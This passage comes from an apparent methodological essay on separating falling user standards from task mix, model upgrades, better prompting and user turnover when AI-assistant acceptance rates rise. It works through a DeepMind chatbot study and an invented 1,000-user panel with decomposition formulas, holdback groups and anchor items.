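For measures such as clicks, Sadeghi and colleagues count an absent user as zero. This doesn't work for acceptance, because someone who receives no outputs has no acceptance rate. Lee's trimming bounds can help, since users were randomly assigned to groups. Anchor items address the problem more directly, because the company can pay former users to judge them too.

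Some people would refuse to go without an assistant, as some of METR's developers did, so varying which model people use is more practical. A company could give one random group a stronger model for three months and then ask everyone to judge the same anchor items. If the group with the stronger model rejected more of the items, exposure to better outputs would have raised their standards.

### Five days with a chatbot

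*Tailored to you*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, comes close to some of these designs. Participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, one that received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a control that had no personal information or memory of earlier sessions.

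Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, a dropout rate of 9.75%. The researchers excluded seven more for failing both attention checks and analysed the other 992. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.22).

Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by an average of 0.14 points per session, or about 0.56 points between the first day and the fifth. The increases didn't differ significantly between versions, so personalisation cannot explain them. In the control group, the chatbot couldn't have improved by remembering earlier conversations.

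Dropout was similar in each group, so it should not bias the comparison between versions. It could still bias the trend that all three groups share, because people who became disappointed may have left. But dropout is unlikely to account for the whole rise. To cancel out the rise, the 108 people who left after the first session would have had to lower their ratings by about 5 points on average.

The study can't show whether participants lowered their standards, learned what the chatbot was good at, or got better at describing their problems. Nobody graded the answers independently, and the topics changed from day to day. Participants designed a "blueprint" for a healthy relationship on the first day and planned a difficult conversation on the fifth, and a chatbot may be more useful for planning a conversation.

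Ratings of the answers' appropriateness stayed flat, which is weak evidence against a general rise in leniency. Greater leniency might have raised these ratings too, unless they were already near the top of the scale.

After the fifth session, the researchers tested participants on suggestions of known quality. The chatbot proposed unusual uses for a household object, some plausible and some impossible, and participants decided which to accept. People whose chatbot had remembered earlier conversations accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the control group. They accepted slightly more plausible ones (p = 0.027), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants took the test only once, so it can show differences between the chatbot versions but not whether anyone's standard changed.

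Two additions would make the design much more informative. The researchers could recruit another random group that starts on the fifth day, with the same topic as everyone else. They could also have participants judge two matched sets of fixed answers, one on the first day and one on the last, with half seeing the sets in the opposite order. If the long-exposed participants rated the chatbot more highly than the new group did but judged the fixed answers as strictly as before, familiarity or better prompting would be a more likely explanation than lower standards.

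## A complete worked example, from raw trend to estimate

The example below applies these methods to an invented panel of users. Their falling standards raise acceptance by 2 percentage points, but the average acceptance rate rises by 16.1 points.

### The invented panel

In month 1 an assistant has 1,000 users. Half are tolerant and accept 90% of outputs on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones. The other half are demanding and accept 70% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. Each user has ten conversations a month about easy tasks and ten about hard ones. Tolerant users therefore accept 80% of outputs overall, demanding users accept 60%, and the average across all users is 70%.

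By month 6, 50 tolerant and 250 demanding users have left, and 300 tolerant newcomers have joined. Each user now brings 15 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, which raises the share of easy tasks by 0.25. Because acceptance is 20 points higher on easy tasks, this shift adds 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. A new model adds 4 points for everyone. Among the users who stayed, better prompting adds 1 point and lower standards add 2.

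| Group in month 6 | Users | Rate with month 1's tasks and model | Easier tasks | New model | Better prompting | Lower standards | Month 6 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant, stayed | 450 | 80% | +5 | +4 | +1 | +2 | 92% |
| Demanding, stayed | 250 | 60% | +5 | +4 | +1 | +2 | 72% |
| Tolerant newcomers | 300 | 80% | +5 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 89% |

The new average is 0.45 × 92 + 0.25 × 72 + 0.30 × 89 = 86.1%. The analyst sees only the log, without the labels "tolerant" and "demanding", and makes six comparisons.

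| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 6 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone present | 70.0% | 86.1% | 16.1 |
| Newcomers left out | 70.0% | 84.9% | 14.9 |
| Remaining users against their own month 1 | 72.9% | 84.9% | 12.0 |
| Remaining users at month 1's task mix | 72.9% | 79.9% | 7.0 |
| The same comparison in a holdback on the old model | 72.9% | 75.9% | 3.0 |
| Remaining users' verdicts on anchor items | 72.9% | 74.9% | 2.0 |

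### Newcomers and leavers

Attributing the whole raw rise to a change in standards assumes that nothing else changed. Under the threshold model, a rise from 70% to 86.1% would mean that a typical user's standard had fallen by about 0.56 standard deviations. Lower standards caused only the rise from 72.9% to 74.9%, which corresponds to a fall of about 0.06 standard deviations.

Without the newcomers, the month 6 average is (450 × 92 + 250 × 72)/700 = 84.9%. This step assumes that an analyst can use the log to distinguish newcomers from existing users with new accounts. The month 1 figure still includes the 300 people who left, most of them demanding, so the 14.9-point rise does not show that existing users became that much easier to satisfy.

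The 700 people who stayed had an acceptance rate of (450 × 80 + 250 × 60)/700 = 72.9% in month 1, so their rate rose by 12.0 points. Comparing them with their own past is safe here because the differences between tolerant and demanding users are permanent, not the result of one bad month. To apply the 12 points to all 1,000 original users, the analyst must also assume that the leavers would have changed as the stayers did.

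Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, give a formula that covers both steps. They designed it to split the growth of an economy's average productivity among firms that survive, open and close. For acceptance rates it becomes

total change = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + *e*(*E*₂ − *S*₂) + *x*(*S*₁ − *X*₁),

where *S* is the average among people who stayed, *E* among newcomers and *X* among leavers, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and later period. The newcomers' share of the later period is *e*, and the leavers' share of the earlier one is *x*. The leavers accepted 63.3% in month 1, so the formula gives 12.0 + 0.3 × (89 − 84.9) + 0.3 × (72.9 − 63.3) = 12.0 + 1.2 + 2.9 = 16.1 points.

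The formula compares newcomers with the remaining users in month 6. An older method compares them with the month 1 average of 70%, which attributes 0.3 × (89 − 70) = 5.7 points to newcomers and only 8.4 to the remaining users. That overstates the newcomers' contribution, because they arrived after the tasks had become easier and the model better. Melitz and Polanec found that biases of this kind accounted for up to 10 percentage points of growth in Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity grew by 40 to 50% between 1995 and 2000.

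Every remaining user's expected acceptance rate has risen by 12.0 points, but this doesn't mean that each of them has become 12 points more lenient, because easier tasks and a better model also raised the rate. An analyst who stopped at this figure would no longer be mistaking new users for changed ones, but would still be counting the effects of easier tasks and a better model as lower standards.

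### The tasks and the model

With month 1's task mix, the tolerant users who stayed would accept 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 77 = 87% in month 6, and the demanding users who stayed would accept 67%. Their combined average is 79.9%, a rise of 7.0 points. This step assumes that "easy" and "hard" describe the same kinds of work in both months, and that lower standards did not cause the shift towards easy tasks.

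An analyst who stopped at 7.0 points would attribute to the users the 4 points that came from the new model. Suppose the company also kept a random group of 1,000 users on the old model, and this holdback had the same pattern of departures and the same shift in tasks. Among those who stay in the holdback, acceptance weighted to month 1's task mix rises from 72.9% to 75.9%. This 3.0-point rise would have happened without the upgrade, provided that the holdback's members did not use the new model elsewhere.

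Attributing those 3.0 points to a change in users also assumes that nothing else changed over the same period. A holiday that made everyone less exacting would affect both groups equally, so it would not show up in the holdback comparison. The hours sampled also matter, because Anthropic found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. If the month 1 sample came from office hours and the month 6 sample from evenings, they would contain different work. Sampling the same hours and days of the week in both months removes that problem but not seasonal differences.

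The upgrade's effect can also vary with the calendar. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report that seasonal changes and other system updates could outweigh the slow changes in Google's users that they wanted to measure. They found it "basically impossible" to adjust for this through modelling, so they gave both groups the same treatment after the experiment, leaving the groups different only in past exposure. Here the company would move the holdback to the new model in month 7. If the two groups then accepted equally many outputs, that would support the assumption that the upgrade had not changed people's standards or prompting.

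### The anchor items

An estimate of 3.0 points would overstate the fall in standards by half, because better prompting accounts for 1 of the 3 points. To separate the two effects, the remaining users in the main panel judge 20 fixed outputs in month 1 and a matched set of 20 in month 6, with half of the users seeing the sets in the opposite order. Both sets match the month 1 conversations in quality and in the balance of easy and hard tasks. Acceptance rises from 72.9% to 74.9%, and the users' own prompts cannot have affected this rise.

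The 2.0 points measure a drop in standards only if people judge the test outputs as they judge work they need, read them as carefully in month 6 as in month 1, and are not responding to something else that changed over that period. Subtracting 2.0 from 3.0 to estimate the effect of prompting also assumes that standards fell by the same amount in the holdback and the main panel.

Each adjustment shrinks the estimate but doesn't make it more precise. If random variation in individual verdicts were the only source of error, the 95% intervals would be roughly as follows.

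| Estimate | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining users against their own month 1 | 12.0 | 11.1 to 12.9 |
| At month 1's task mix | 7.0 | 5.9 to 8.1 |
| In the holdback | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| On anchor items | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Better prompting, by subtraction | 1.0 | -0.5 to 2.5 |

The analyst could conclude that standards had fallen, but not that prompting had improved. With a tenth as many users, the interval for the anchor items would run from about -1.1 to 5.1, and even the fall in standards would be uncertain.

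### How wrong the leavers could make the answer

Nobody observed the 300 leavers in month 6. *Attrition in longitudinal data is primarily selective with respect to level* (Salthouse, 2019) offers some reason to think they would have changed as the remaining users did. In Salthouse's research on cognitive ageing, people who dropped out differed from those who stayed mainly in how well they performed, and much less in how fast their performance changed. But assistant users can leave because their standards are rising, which has no obvious counterpart in memory tests.

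Suppose the users who left would have become stricter, with their acceptance on the anchor items falling by 3 points. Average acceptance among the original 1,000 users would then have risen by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. The leavers' acceptance would have had to fall by 0.7 × 2/0.3 = 4.7 points for the average to show no fall in standards.

A break-even figure like this lets readers judge an assumption they cannot test with the data. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical research, describes a precedent from 1959, when Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hidden factor could explain why smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer. They did not rule out such a factor, but they showed that it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

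### When the order of the steps matters

If the analyst had adjusted for the task mix first, the raw rise would have dropped from 16.1 to 11.1 points, and the mix would still have accounted for 5.0. The order makes no difference because easier tasks add the same 5 points for everyone, with either model.

Lower standards, by contrast, affect only the people who stayed. Removing the effect of lower standards while the newcomers are still in the average reduces the average by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points instead of 2.0. The 1.4 points are the contribution of lower standards to the month 6 average, and the 2.0 points are the change among remaining users.

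The order matters more when one change alters the effect of another. Suppose the new model adds 14 points on hard tasks but subtracts 6 on easy ones. At month 1's mix, it still adds 0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 6 = 4 points. At month 6's mix, it subtracts 1 point, because 0.25 × 14 − 0.75 × 6 = −1. With this model, the acceptance rate is the same on hard and easy tasks, so the change in mix no longer has an effect.

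| Order of adjustment | Points credited to task mix | Points credited to new model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task mix first | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Model first | +5 | -1 | +4 |

One analyst would report that the upgrade helped, and another that it did harm. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (Naszodi, 2021) recommends reporting the joint effect separately, as Kitagawa's three-part formula does. Here the formula gives +5 for the mix, +4 for the model and -5 for the joint effect. If the joint effect is zero, every order gives the same answer.

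Naszodi shows that the sign can also flip in real data. She used census records to measure how changing preferences affected the share of couples with equal education. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the estimated effect of preferences was negative on its own but positive when the joint effect was included.

Regressions have a similar problem when analysts add correlated controls one at a time, because the influence they attribute to each control depends on the order (Gelbach 2016, *When Do Covariates Matter?*). In Anthropic's study of experienced Claude users, for example, controlling for the task first narrowed the gap in success by about 2 points, but in a different order the task control might have narrowed it by more or less. Gelbach's method avoids this by calculating each control's contribution from the regression that contains all of them.

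The order of the adjustments does not affect the final estimate if the analyst always includes the same people and holds the same task mix fixed. The choice of mix can still affect the estimate, unless acceptance rose equally on both kinds of task.

### What a report should publish

Studies often omit the figures that readers need for these checks. *Attrition in developmental psychology* reviewed 541 longitudinal studies published from 2009 to 2012 and found that their reporting of dropout fell short of the American Psychological Association's recommendations. A report on acceptance over time should include at least the following:

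- The number of users and conversations in each period, with arrivals, departures and exclusions counted separately. The invented panel has 1,000 users and 20,000 conversations in both months, which would conceal the replacement of 300 people.
- Departure rates by early satisfaction. In the panel, 10% of tolerant users left and 50% of demanding ones. A real report would group users by their acceptance rate in the first month.
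- The task mix in each period, with the acceptance rate for each kind of task. These should be actual percentages. Hicke and Tomlinson give Copilot's completion rates only relative to the first day, so outsiders cannot use them to standardise the trend.
- The model versions in use and the dates of every change, including changes to any model that labels tasks or grades outputs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires the exact version, configuration and date of the study, and asks researchers to acknowledge whatever a commercial provider does not disclose.
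- Unadjusted and adjusted estimates side by side, with intervals and the number of users behind each. The report should also state which adjustments the analysts planned before seeing the data.
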